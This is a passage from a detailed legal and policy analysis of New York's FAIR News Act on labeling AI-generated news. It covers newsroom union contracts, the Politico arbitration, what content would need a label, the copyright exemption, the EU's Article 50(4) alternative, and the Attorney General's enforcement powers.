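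Other contracts allow AI to eliminate work but provide retraining, transfers to other roles or larger severance. Some only create a forum for discussion. The New York Times' technology workers went on strike for eight days before winning a contract that sets up a committee on generative AI, which meets twice a year if the union asks.

The publisher Ziff Davis accepted a labeling clause that is broader than the bill's. According to NewsGuild-CWA, the clause covers anything that AI has created, selected or changed, even partly, in a publication that carries union members' bylines. The bill would require a label only if AI "substantially" created the content and the content could not be copyrighted. A reporter's own article with one AI-written paragraph would need a label under the Ziff Davis contract, but almost certainly not under the bill.

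The same contract requires human direction and editorial review of anything generative AI creates, much as the deleted section 1154 would have. But Nieman Lab, which reviewed it in 2024, noted that the contract does not specifically restrict what AI may do in the editorial process, so the company could have AI draft whole articles if people with editing responsibilities supervised it.

### The Politico arbitration

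A dispute at the political news company Politico tested whether a union could enforce such clauses. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, which covers energy and the environment, belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of the NewsGuild. They reached their first contract after 20 months of negotiations, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*, and ratified it in 2024.

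The contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. If Politico uses AI in newsgathering, it must follow its own ethical standards and have a person oversee the AI.

In August 2024 the union began filing grievances, which are formal complaints under its contract, about two products. Live Summaries produced running AI coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited Politico journalists' work. When management did not settle the grievances, the union took them to arbitration, where a private adjudicator makes a binding decision on what the contract requires.

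The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had launched both products without the required notice or bargaining. It had placed the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and left factual errors in them uncorrected. The Report-Builder's output contained "glaring errors" and had no editorial review either. The arbitrator wrote that AI clearly won on speed, but that on accuracy and accountability these tools "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Newer models may well do better than these two products from 2024, but Politico would have owed the union notice even if every summary had been perfect.

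These details come from the winning side, but management did not dispute them in public. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) printed in full a statement to staff from Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris. They said that they respected the decision, and that the company had to adapt quickly and did not plan on "being left behind".

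The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The FAIR News Act would probably have applied to Live Summaries if it had been in force. The bill covers any news content accessible in New York, and text that AI writes and nobody edits is the clearest case for a label. But Politico could have complied by adding a one-line label at the top of the page, without correcting the errors below it. The contract gave the journalists a right to object before the launch and, when management ignored that right, a way to have the product withdrawn. The ruling came more than a year after the convention, though, too late to help anyone who had read the faulty coverage.

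A union contract also protects only the people it covers. About one in six journalists employed at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41% said they would join one if they could, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. The bill's main advantage over bargaining is that it would apply to publishers with no union.

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal group that opposes the bill, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that lawmakers could instead keep the state from interfering with collective bargaining. That would help unions that already have bargaining power, but not reporters without a union. The deleted sections would have given many of those reporters notice of new AI tools and some protection against being replaced by them.

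## Which content must carry a label

Apart from its duties toward staff, the FAIR News Act is essentially one long sentence in section 1802, which relies on the definitions in section 1801. Content must carry a label if it comes from news media, can be seen or heard by people in New York, was made using generative AI, and was "substantially" created by that use. Content that meets all four conditions needs no label if the copyright exemption applies.

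### News media

The New York State Senate's text of the bill defines news media broadly, as any publication or programming, in any medium, that provides "news, weather, traffic, sports, or entertainment reports or programming". Its examples include newspapers, cable television, newsletters and podcasts. The bill sets no minimum audience, revenue or staff, so a retired teacher who emails local football results to 200 subscribers would count.

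The bill's definition of a news organization seems broad enough to include anyone who regularly reports news on Substack or Twitch. Issues of Trust's *We need AI regulation, but we also need to get it right*, an essay in an online newsletter, still criticizes the bill for targeting news organizations when many people now get their information from influencers and independent writers. In the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), Purnell objects to the definition's breadth because small outlets cannot absorb legal costs the way national ones can.

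The definition probably covers some content by accident. "Entertainment programming" ordinarily includes comedies and game shows, so an AI-animated sitcom could need a label. A judge might avoid that result by pointing to the bill's title and findings, which are about news.

The bill also doesn't define "news media content". The phrase could mean only news reports or everything a news outlet publishes, including horoscopes and quizzes. The wider reading fits the words better, but the sponsors talked only about news when they announced the bill's passage.

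### Access from New York

The bill covers content that is "published, broadcast, or otherwise disseminated or accessible" in New York, even if the publisher has no office or readers there. Almost any website is accessible from the state unless its owner blocks visitors from there, so an AI-written weather report on Cleveland.com would be subject to the same rule as one from a newspaper in Buffalo. Whether a New York court could penalize a publisher that does no business in the state is a separate question of jurisdiction.

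The sponsors described a narrower rule. Their announcement, which the Writers Guild of America East published, refers to news organizations "operating in" New York. The legislature could have written that limit into the bill, but the bill does not include it.

The word "accessible" also makes it unclear whether archived articles need labels. An AI-written article from 2025 will still be accessible when the bill takes effect, and the bill has no exception for older material. Courts usually assume that a new law applies only to future conduct unless the legislature makes clear that it also covers past conduct. A publisher could rely on that assumption, but the Attorney General could argue that keeping an unlabeled article online is present conduct.

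### Generative AI

The bill's definition of generative AI borrows the term "artificial intelligence model" from the New York State Senate's *Section 1420*, part of the RAISE Act. Such a model can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Software that only follows rules a programmer wrote in advance does not infer in this sense. The borrowed definition would already be in force when the bill took effect, because Section 1420 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the FAIR News Act could not take effect before February.

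To count as generative, a model must also be "self-supervised" and imitate its input data to produce synthetic content. Only the first stage of a chatbot's training, in which it learns to predict the next word, is self-supervised. Developers then train it further on answers that people have written or rated. Many speech generators learn from recordings paired with transcripts, which is not purely self-supervised. A publisher could argue that both kinds of tool fall outside the definition.

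A court would probably reject that argument for chatbots, because a definition that excluded ChatGPT would leave the bill with almost nothing to regulate. The argument is more likely to succeed for speech generators. New York's law on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a human relationship) avoids the problem because its nearly identical definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, omits "self-supervised".

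### "Substantially" created

Most disputes would concern the last condition, that the content was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The bill sets no minimum percentage and does not say whether to measure AI's contribution by word count or by importance. Suppose a chatbot writes 200 words of a 900-word article and a reporter writes the rest. By word count, AI created 22% of the article, which may not seem substantial, but the answer is less obvious if those 200 words contain the article's main conclusion.

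The answer also depends on whether AI's share is measured within each item or across the whole page or program. If AI writes a two-minute segment of a half-hour newscast, it has written all of the segment but only about 7% of the newscast. The bill's list of places for the label includes an "image" and a "graphic" as well as a "page", which suggests that each item counts separately, but the bill is not explicit on this point.

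The verbs "compose", "author" and "create" exclude some uses of AI because they refer to making the content itself. A reporter who searched thousands of court records with AI and then wrote the story unaided would not need to label it. Using AI to transcribe an interview for notes would not require a label either. The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) described the test more loosely, as whether AI was "substantially used" for the content, which could include the court-records story. The sponsors' announcement describes a narrower test, under which the label is for news "not generated by a human being". A judge would start from the words of the bill and would not be bound by either description.

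Translation is harder to classify than research. Every word of an AI-translated article comes from a machine, but a reporter may have supplied all of its facts, quotations and structure. About a third of the British journalists in the Reuters Institute's survey used AI for translation at least monthly. New York's 2025 law on "synthetic performers", computer-made people who appear in advertisements, exempts ads in which AI only translates a human performer's words (S.8420-A; New York State Senate, 2025). The FAIR News Act has no such exception, and the Attorney General could argue that the legislature left it out deliberately.

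Another pending bill, S.7847, would require any publication that contains any use of generative AI to identify that AI composed certain parts of it, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*. Having no threshold would avoid arguments over what "substantially" means, but a single AI-written sentence would trigger the requirement. S.7847 also covers "other information communication technology", which could describe almost any software in a newsroom.

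### What the label must contain

The label must state that the content "was substantially created by generative artificial intelligence". The bill does not require those exact words or prevent a publisher from adding that an editor checked the facts. A phrase such as "AI-assisted" would probably not be enough, because it describes a smaller role for AI.

The required label describes some content poorly. It applies to content that a person made "through the use of" AI, but it must attribute the creation to AI itself. If no exemption applied, an editor who spent a day directing and correcting a chatbot would have to publish the same label as a website that posted the chatbot's first answer.

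The label must appear conspicuously at the top of visual content and be spoken at the start of audio. It takes four or five seconds to read aloud, which is a large part of a twenty-second traffic bulletin, and listeners who tune in late will miss it. For video, "top" could mean the upper edge of the picture or the beginning of the clip, and the bill does not set a minimum time on screen.

Neither the bill nor the advertising law defines "conspicuously." *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, suggests that advertisers look to the Federal Trade Commission's "clear and conspicuous" standard. The FTC, the main federal consumer-protection agency, expects a disclosure to appear close to the claim it concerns, in type large and legible enough, and for long enough, that people notice and understand it. A publisher that followed this standard could not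 print the label in pale gray type or hide it behind a link.

Many existing disclosures would fall short of the bill's requirements. Cox (2026), in *New York Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated News*, reported on the FAIR News Act and ended the story with a note that it had been prepared "with the assistance of AI tools" under Cox's direction and editing. Readers cannot tell from the note whether AI substantially created the story or only helped. The bill would require a label only in the first case, and the note would then be in the wrong place and too weakly worded to comply.

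Issues of Trust asks whether a television program could comply with a general statement at the end that AI had helped write portions of the broadcast. It almost certainly could not, because the label has to come at the top and viewers would not learn which portions AI had helped write.

### Five examples

The examples below all come from an imaginary news site that people in New York can visit. They ignore the copyright exemption, which could remove the duty to label in several cases.

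| Content | Was generative AI used? | Did it substantially create the content? | Is a label required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report from a fixed template | No | No | No |
| Reporter's draft polished by a chatbot | Yes | Not if the changes are light | Usually not |
| AI summary box above a human-written article | Yes | Yes, if the box counts separately | Probably, for the box |
| Cloned voice reading a human script | Probably | Disputed | Disputed |
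| AI illustration beside a reported story | Yes | Yes, for the illustration | Yes, for the illustration |

A weather report made from a template is the clearest case of content that needs no label. A programmer writes a sentence such as "Expect a high of __ degrees with winds from the __", and software fills in the blanks with values from a forecast. The software does not infer how to write the sentence and was not trained on data. If a news site gave the same values to a language model and published the report it wrote, that report would probably need a label, even if the two reports were word for word the same.

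"Polishing" a draft can mean anything from correcting commas to rewriting every sentence. Correcting spelling and grammar, as programs like Grammarly do, does not create an article in any ordinary sense. People disagree about whether a complete rewrite does, because the chatbot produced most of the words but the reporter chose what to report.

Whether the summary box needs a label depends on whether the bill's test applies to the whole page or only to the box. A 60-word summary above a 900-word article is about 6% of the text on the page, so the page would not need a label, but the box alone is entirely AI-written. The bill's findings mention "summaries" among the things AI can quickly generate, which supports treating the box as separate content. A label at the top of the page could make readers think that AI had written the article too. The sensible solution is to label the top of the box,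 although a strict reading of "top of the page, webpage" might not allow it.

The most disputed example is an AI-cloned voice reading a story that a reporter wrote. There is a good argument for a label, because the findings name voice actors among the workers the legislature wants to protect, and the definition of generative AI includes audio. A publisher could respond that the content of a news report is its information, which a synthetic voice only delivers, and that the speech generator was not "self-supervised". The advertising law avoids this dispute by exempting audio advertisements.

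An AI illustration beside a reported story needs a label even though the story does not, because the bill lists images and graphics separately from pages. The bill requires the statement on the top of the image, so the small credit line that newspapers usually print underneath would not satisfy it.

### The vagueness objection

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who studies the use of AI in hiring, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the word "substantial" is "very amorphous". She asked whether journalists would be allowed to use AI to polish grammar but not to do research, and worried that newsrooms acting in good faith could break the law. The verbs in the bill mostly resolve the question about research, but not the one about polishing.

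Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, bases a legal argument on the same concern. Calvert writes that because the bill does not define how much AI input is too much, publishers lack adequate notice of when it applies, and the Attorney General gets "vast leeway" to decide what is substantial.

The argument relies on the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which courts can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it requires. The doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, so it is separate from whether the label is compelled speech. A leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). Fox had aired two awards shows in which celebrities swore, and ABC had aired about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. The Federal Communications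 Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, later adopted a stricter policy on such brief incidents and applied it to these earlier broadcasts. The Court ruled for the broadcasters because the policy in force when the shows aired had not given them fair notice that such incidents could be violations.

The opinion gives two reasons for the doctrine. People need to know what the law requires of them, and officials need enough guidance not to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts must apply both requirements rigorously when a law affects speech, so that uncertainty does not discourage lawful speech. A rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, but not just because a violation is hard to prove.

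That distinction weakens part of the case against the bill. Schellmann and Issues of Trust both question whether officials could find out how much AI contributed to a story. This is a serious practical problem, but it is one of proof. The missing unit of measurement is better described as vagueness, because even with a complete record of how a newscast was made, a judge would not know whether to assess the segment or the whole program.

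The best reply is that courts apply words like "substantial" all the time. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, but said it did not doubt other criminal laws with terms such as "substantial risk". Those laws generally depend on how risky a defendant's actual conduct was, whereas the sentencing law made judges imagine a typical version of the crime. The FAIR News Act is closer to those other laws, because a judge would look at how a newsroom made a particular article. The bill's penalties are also civil, and courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

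But *Johnson* also rejected the idea that a vague law is valid merely because it clearly covers some cases, so New York could not defend the bill just by pointing to articles that AI wrote from start to finish. Judges have had decades to work out what a substantial risk is, but they have no comparable experience with content "substantially created" by AI. The bill gives the Attorney General no power to issue binding rules on the subject, so publishers might have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what "substantially" means.

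The copyright exemption would remove many of the hardest cases. Articles that mix human and AI writing often qualify for copyright, so most of what remains is content that AI made almost entirely, to which "substantially" is easy to apply. The R Street Institute commentary argues that the exemption instead adds to the confusion, because publishers would also have to judge each item under copyright law. Purnell expects them to label everything as a precaution or stop using AI. The bill has no penalty for an unnecessary label, but labeling everything would give readers false information about articles that people had mostly written.

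A court seems more likely to interpret "substantially" than to strike it down as vague. But a definition that specified the unit of content and excluded editing and translation would prevent a lot of litigation.

### Who must add the label

The bill does not say who must add the label. The grammatical subject of "shall conspicuously imprint" is the content, not a person or company. A court would have to decide whether the duty falls on the reporter, the publisher, the company that supplied the material or all of them. The publisher is the most natural choice, but the question matters a great deal when a newspaper or station publishes material it did not make.

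Local newspapers depend on stories from wire services, which sell the same reports to many outlets, and local television stations depend on programs from national networks. The New York State Broadcasters Association warns that a station could be liable for an international report produced outside New York, even if the station did not know that AI was involved. The bill's text supports this reading, because it covers anything broadcast in the state, wherever it originated, and does not require the Attorney General to prove that the publisher knew about the AI.

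Regulators sometimes pursue local stations over network programs, as they did over the police drama in the Fox case. The FCC fined 45 ABC-affiliated stations $27,500 each for one episode, about $1.24 million in total, before an appeals court canceled the fines. The parallel is not exact, because broadcasters could see the nudity on the screen, but a station usually cannot tell from a finished news report whether AI wrote it.

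The advertising law protects publishers much better. It puts the duty only on an advertiser who produces or creates the ad and has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. Newspapers, stations and streaming services that only carry the ad are exempt. These protections were deliberate, according to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *Governor Hochul Signs “Synthetic Performers” AI Legislation Into Law With Broadcast Protections* (2025), which says the association was "very much involved" in drafting the law.

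Copying the advertising law's wording into the FAIR News Act would solve the broadcasters' problem, but publishers would then be liable only if they actually knew about the AI. A newspaper would be safer not asking its suppliers whether they used AI, and a section like the Chicago Sun-Times's list of invented books could appear again as a result. A rule that covered publishers who knew or should have known about the AI would be better. A station would have to ask its network or wire service, but it would not be liable if it had good reason to believe a false answer.

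## The exemption for content that can be copyrighted

The bill's labeling rule ends with a sentence that could remove most of its effect: "If the content is eligible for copyright registration such disclosure requirement shall not apply." A publisher would have to label an item only if generative AI had substantially created it and copyright law would not protect it. Copyright protects almost everything people write, so the bill's reach depends on how much a person must contribute to AI-made content before copyright applies. New York cannot set that threshold because copyright is federal law, and the federal courts and the US Copyright Office are still working out how it applies to AI.

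### The human authorship rule

US copyright law protects only expression that a person created. The leading ruling on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided on 18 March 2025. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture and listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal.

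The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the owner has to sign a document to transfer it. Such provisions make little sense for a machine, and the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. Thaler also argued that he owned the picture as the machine's employer. The Act does treat an employer as the author of what its staff produce, which is why newspapers own their reporters' articles. But the court held that a person must have created the work, so a newspaper cannot become the author of a chatbot's article just by "employing" the chatbot.

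The court confirmed that people can own copyright in work they make with AI's help, but it did not decide how much they have to contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling, and the law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that they could still take up human authorship in a later case.

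A lawsuit in Colorado, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is closer to what happens in newsrooms. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at a state fair, and sued in September 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register it. Allen likens the generator to a camera. In its *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (January 2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argued that the image Midjourney produced cannot be copyrighted and that Allen then "modestly revised" it with Photoshop and other software. Two websites that follow the case, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, list no ruling.

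If the judge decided that directing Midjourney made Allen an author, a reporter who used careful instructions to get an article from a chatbot could make the same argument, and the exemption might cover the article. But a trial judge's decision in Colorado would not bind courts in New York.

### What the Copyright Office counts as human work

The most detailed guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments. Courts do not have to follow it, but it is especially relevant to this bill because the exemption depends on eligibility for registration, and the Office decides what to register.

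Using AI as an assistant does not affect copyright. A reporter who asks a chatbot for story ideas or an outline and then writes the article unaided is its author.

Prompts, the instructions a user types into an AI system, do not by themselves make the user an author, however detailed they are. The Office compares them to a client's directions to an artist. The client supplies ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the artist turns them into a picture. To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to Gemini. The resulting image did not follow some of the instructions and included an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

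Repeatedly revising a prompt does not make the output copyrightable, because copyright protects creative expression, not effort. Picking the best of many results does not make it copyrightable either. The Copyright Office limited these conclusions to the technology available at the time and accepted that future tools might give users enough control to count as authors. If it changed its position, more AI-written news would become exempt from New York's label without a vote by the state legislature.

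However, the Office treats a user's own work as copyrightable when it remains recognizable in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand, then used an AI system to turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Office registered the result, but only for the human work that was still clearly visible in it. Similarly, if a reporter pastes a rough draft into a chatbot, any of the reporter's sentences that survive are still human expression. If the reporter pastes in only scores or vote counts, the reporter has contributed nothing that copyright protects, because nobody can copyright facts.

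The Copyright Office also accepts that a person may edit AI material "to such a degree that the modifications meet the standard for copyright protection", according to guidance quoted in Sookman's *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (2025). That standard is low, since the Supreme Court required only a slight amount of creativity in *Feist* (1991), a dispute over telephone listings, and observed that most works have enough. Correcting a misspelled name would not meet it, but rewriting the first three paragraphs of an article almost certainly would, although the copyright would cover only the new wording.

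People can also get copyright by selecting and arranging AI material creatively. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney, the Office registered the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures. The law firm Linklaters explains in *Copyrightability of AI-generated materials and US copyright law* that when a larger human work includes AI material, only the AI material is unprotected. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that contained AI material.

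### The whole page or the AI-made part

The comic book as a whole could be registered for copyright, but its pictures could not. A news page with an AI illustration is in the same position, and the bill does not specify whether "the content" in the exemption means the page or the illustration.

The table shows how both readings apply to the five examples from the imaginary news site. It adds a sixth, in which a chatbot writes an article from a police press release and an editor corrects two typing errors before publishing it.

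| Content | If "the content" is the whole page | If "the content" is only the AI-made part |
|---|---|---|
| Weather report from a fixed template | No label, because no generative AI was used | No label, for the same reason |
| Reporter's draft polished by a chatbot | No label | No label if the reporter's wording survives |
| AI summary box above a human-written article | No label | Label on the box |
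| Cloned voice reading a human script | No label | Disputed, because the voice is AI-made but the words are not |
| AI illustration beside a reported story | No label | Label on the illustration |
| AI article with two corrected typing errors | Label, unless other human work on the page counts | Label |

A judge who treats the summary box as separate content under the labeling rule should do the same under the exemption, even though the publisher would prefer to apply the exemption to the whole page. The box would then need a label. The exemption comes right after the labeling rule and uses the same word, "content", and courts presume that a repeated term keeps its meaning. The D.C. Circuit applied that presumption to the word "author" in Thaler's case.

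If the judge instead used the whole page for both, the page would not need a label either, even without the exemption, because AI would have written too little of it to have "substantially" created it.

The whole-page reading also has an awkward result for the last example. If a staff photographer's picture of the police station appears beside the AI article, the publisher could argue that the photograph makes the whole page eligible for copyright. The publisher of a website made entirely of AI articles might claim an exemption because a person chose the stories and arranged them on the front page. There is some precedent for this in a case about a book whose text supposedly came from spirits, where a federal appeals court held that the messages could not be copyrighted but that the compilation could. A New York judge would probably reject such an argument for AI news, because accepting it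 would let almost any publisher avoid the label.

#### Articles with mixed wording

Judging each item separately does not settle every case. Suppose a chatbot writes 700 words of an article and a reporter adds 200 words of original description. AI has substantially created the article by most measures. If the publisher applied for registration, the Office would probably grant it but limit it to the reporter's 200 words. The publisher could then argue that the article is eligible, and the Attorney General could argue that only the 200 words are.

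The publisher has the better argument, because the bill does not require all of the content to be eligible for copyright, and the Copyright Office ordinarily grants mixed works a limited registration. On that reading, a modest amount of original writing by a person would exempt an article written mostly by AI.

Most AI translations of human-written articles are probably exempt by the same reasoning, because the reporter's structure and choice of detail remain recognizable in the new language. That would settle one uncertainty about "substantially created" in publishers' favor, but not for translations of articles that AI wrote.

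### Eligible but not registered

To qualify for the exemption, content must be eligible for copyright registration, but nobody has to register it with the Copyright Office. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists in a fixed form, such as a saved file. Registration is optional, though American owners generally need to register a work before they can sue for infringement.

This spares publishers a lot of paperwork, but in most cases no official would have decided whether an article was eligible. A New York judge would have to work out whether the Copyright Office would have registered it. The Office decides case by case and considers how the work was made, so the judge might need the prompts, the chatbot's first draft and the record of later edits as well as the finished article.

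The bill does not specify who must prove eligibility. Courts generally expect whoever claims an exemption to prove that it applies, and a publisher is far more likely than the Attorney General to have the drafts. The publisher could reply that, before imposing a penalty, the state must prove every part of a violation, including that the content was not eligible. Until a court settled this, a careful newsroom would keep its drafts, although the bill does not require it to. Keeping drafts would not help a newspaper that buys an article from a freelancer or a wire service and never sees how it was written.

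Publishers that register their work with the Copyright Office must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe what the human author contributed. A newspaper could therefore have to tell the federal government about AI text that the exemption would let it keep from its readers.

### Whether the effect would be minimal

The New York State Broadcasters Association expects that the bill's practical effect "may be minimal" because nearly all broadcast content is eligible for copyright. That is true of broadcasting as a whole, but people made most of that content, so it would not need a label even without the exemption. A better test of the bill's effect is how much of the content substantially created by AI would be exempt.

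Most television news may still qualify for the exemption. Even if a chatbot writes the script for a report, a camera operator has usually filmed the footage and an editor has arranged it, and both can be creative contributions. Radio involves less of this human work, so a traffic bulletin that a language model writes and a synthetic voice reads would probably need a label.

The bill would matter most for written news. Nearly all the articles that the 2025 audit of American newspapers classified as mixed would probably be exempt, if people wrote the passages that looked human. The audit classified about 9,700 articles as AI-generated, which is roughly the maximum number in the collection that would have needed a label for their text. The number would be lower if some of those articles began as a reporter's draft.

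The bill would therefore affect a small share of all news, but its effect on some publishers would be significant. Advance Publications uses AI for most of its weather reports, and the bill would still cover those it publishes unedited. It would also cover automated summaries of football results or police statements, as well as AI illustrations and summary boxes if a court judged them separately. Advance already discloses AI use in its routine weather reports, so the bill would change the wording and position of its notices more than what readers know.

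Others share the association's view of how broad the exemption is. Calvert thinks it could protect many stories that journalists write with some AI help, though it would not prevent the Attorney General from investigating how they were made. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeals court's ruling, predicts that the human authorship rule will have a "thin" practical effect because people can still claim copyright in work they make with AI. But the newsletter Issues of Trust finds it unclear how much material would need a label.

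Supporters of the bill can reply that the exemption keeps the label useful. If every article that a chatbot had touched needed a label, labels would soon appear almost everywhere and give readers little information. By exempting work with real human expression in it, the bill would reserve the label for news made almost entirely by machines, which is close to how the sponsors described the rule. It would also spare reporters a label that credited AI with their writing.

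That reply is convincing for a reporter's polished draft, but less so for the article with 700 words written by AI and 200 by a person. Readers might well want to know that AI wrote most of that article, and the exemption would probably cover it.

### Editing without checking

Publishers could try to avoid the label with superficial edits. Correcting typos or approving a draft with one click would not be enough under copyright law, because neither adds creative expression. But the law requires so little creativity that a publisher could add enough quickly. An editor who wrote a lively opening paragraph for an AI article could reasonably claim that the article now qualified for the exemption.

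The larger problem is that copyright depends on original wording, not accuracy. For example, two editors might each receive the same AI-generated article about a town council meeting. One spends an hour comparing it with the recording and corrects a wrong budget figure. The other adds a witty introduction and checks nothing. The first editor's version would still need a label, because a corrected figure is a fact and not creative expression. The second editor's version might be exempt, even though it still contains the wrong figure.

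The Chicago Sun-Times's summer reading list shows the same weakness. If the freelancer had rewritten the book descriptions in a personal style without checking whether the books existed, the list could have qualified for the exemption with all ten invented titles still in it. The exemption gives newsrooms no reason to look for false content, although the legislature cited such content as one reason for the label.

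### The European Union's alternative

The European Union's AI Act has a similar labeling rule, but its exemption depends on editorial oversight instead of copyright. Article 50(4) applies to text generated or manipulated by AI and published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organization using the AI must disclose its use unless two conditions are met: the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

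The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU gave providers of older AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not extend the deadline for labeling published text.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as review. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, including by checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the text loses the exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

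The two editors would get the opposite results in Europe. The editor who compared the article with the recording could publish it without a label if the newspaper took editorial responsibility for it, but the editor who added the witty introduction would need a label. The article with two corrected typing errors would also need one, as would the AI summary box if nobody had reviewed it. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision. An AI translation would be exempt once a person had reviewed it.

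Images and audio come under a separate rule on deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings that could pass for genuine ones. Human review does not exempt deepfakes, so a cloned voice could need a disclosure even if an editor had checked every word.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, gives publishers more practical help. It covers both the design of labels and the exemption for reviewed text. According to the law firm Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content*, regulated media organizations can generally rely on their existing editorial standards. Other publishers have to set up a review process and name someone with editorial responsibility.

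The European rule is broader than New York's in that it covers any organization that publishes such text, including companies and public agencies, and has no "substantially" threshold. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. But a broadcaster that only transmits another company's AI content is not responsible for the label, which would remove one of the New York broadcasters' main objections. Texts published before 2 August 2026 do not need labels either, whereas New York's bill is unclear about archived articles.

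Its exemption may be just as broad. A newspaper whose editors already check every article could let AI write all of them without ever labeling one. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a careful review from a hasty one, so regulators would depend on newsroom records, as the Attorney General would in New York.

An earlier version of New York's bill would have made a similar human review compulsory, but the sponsors deleted that duty. Article 50(4) lets a publisher either check the text or label it. A similar exemption in New York would give newsrooms a reason to look for the kind of factual errors that the audit found. But readers would not learn that AI had written an article if an editor had properly checked it, and telling readers about AI is the bill's main purpose.

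## How the Attorney General would enforce the rule

Section 1803 of the bill sets out in two paragraphs what would happen to a publisher that left off a required label. Most of the wording is standard in New York's consumer-protection statutes, and none of it is specific to the press.

### From suspicion to judgment

An investigation could start with a reader's complaint, a tip from an employee or an article that looked machine-made. The bill sets no minimum level of suspicion for opening one. The Attorney General could "take proof" (collect documents and sworn testimony) and issue subpoenas (formal demands for either). The New York State Senate's text links these powers to a "proposed application" to a court, so the Attorney General would need at least a possible case in mind.

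A publisher could ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena. It could also refuse to comply and wait, because the Attorney General would need a judge's order to enforce the subpoena. If the publisher challenged it, the Attorney General would have to meet the low standard that New York's highest court explained in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), by showing authority over the subject, relevance, and some factual basis for the inquiry.

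The Attorney General would then make "a determination of the relevant facts". Borrello and Fahy argued during the Senate debate over who would decide whether AI had "substantially composed" a story, according to the Post-Journal. Under section 1803, the Attorney General would decide whether to bring a case, and a judge would decide whether the publisher broke the rule.

The case would be a special proceeding, a faster kind of lawsuit that judges decide mainly on written statements and documents. A trial takes place only if the parties disagree about a fact that matters to the outcome. The publisher would get at least five days' notice, rather than the usual minimum of eight. Neither side can normally demand documents from the other without the judge's permission. This favors the Attorney General, who could subpoena the publisher's records before filing.

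A judge who found a violation could issue an injunction against further ones "without requiring proof that any person has, in fact, been injured". The Attorney General would not have to show that the article was wrong or that it had misled anyone. The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that a station could be liable for a story that was "accurate and truthful". That is correct, because the bill's purpose is to tell people how news was made. A publisher under an injunction could keep publishing AI articles as long as it labeled them. Ignoring the injunction would be contempt of court, which can lead to further fines or jail. Such an injunction also raises the First Amendment question of whether it is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication.

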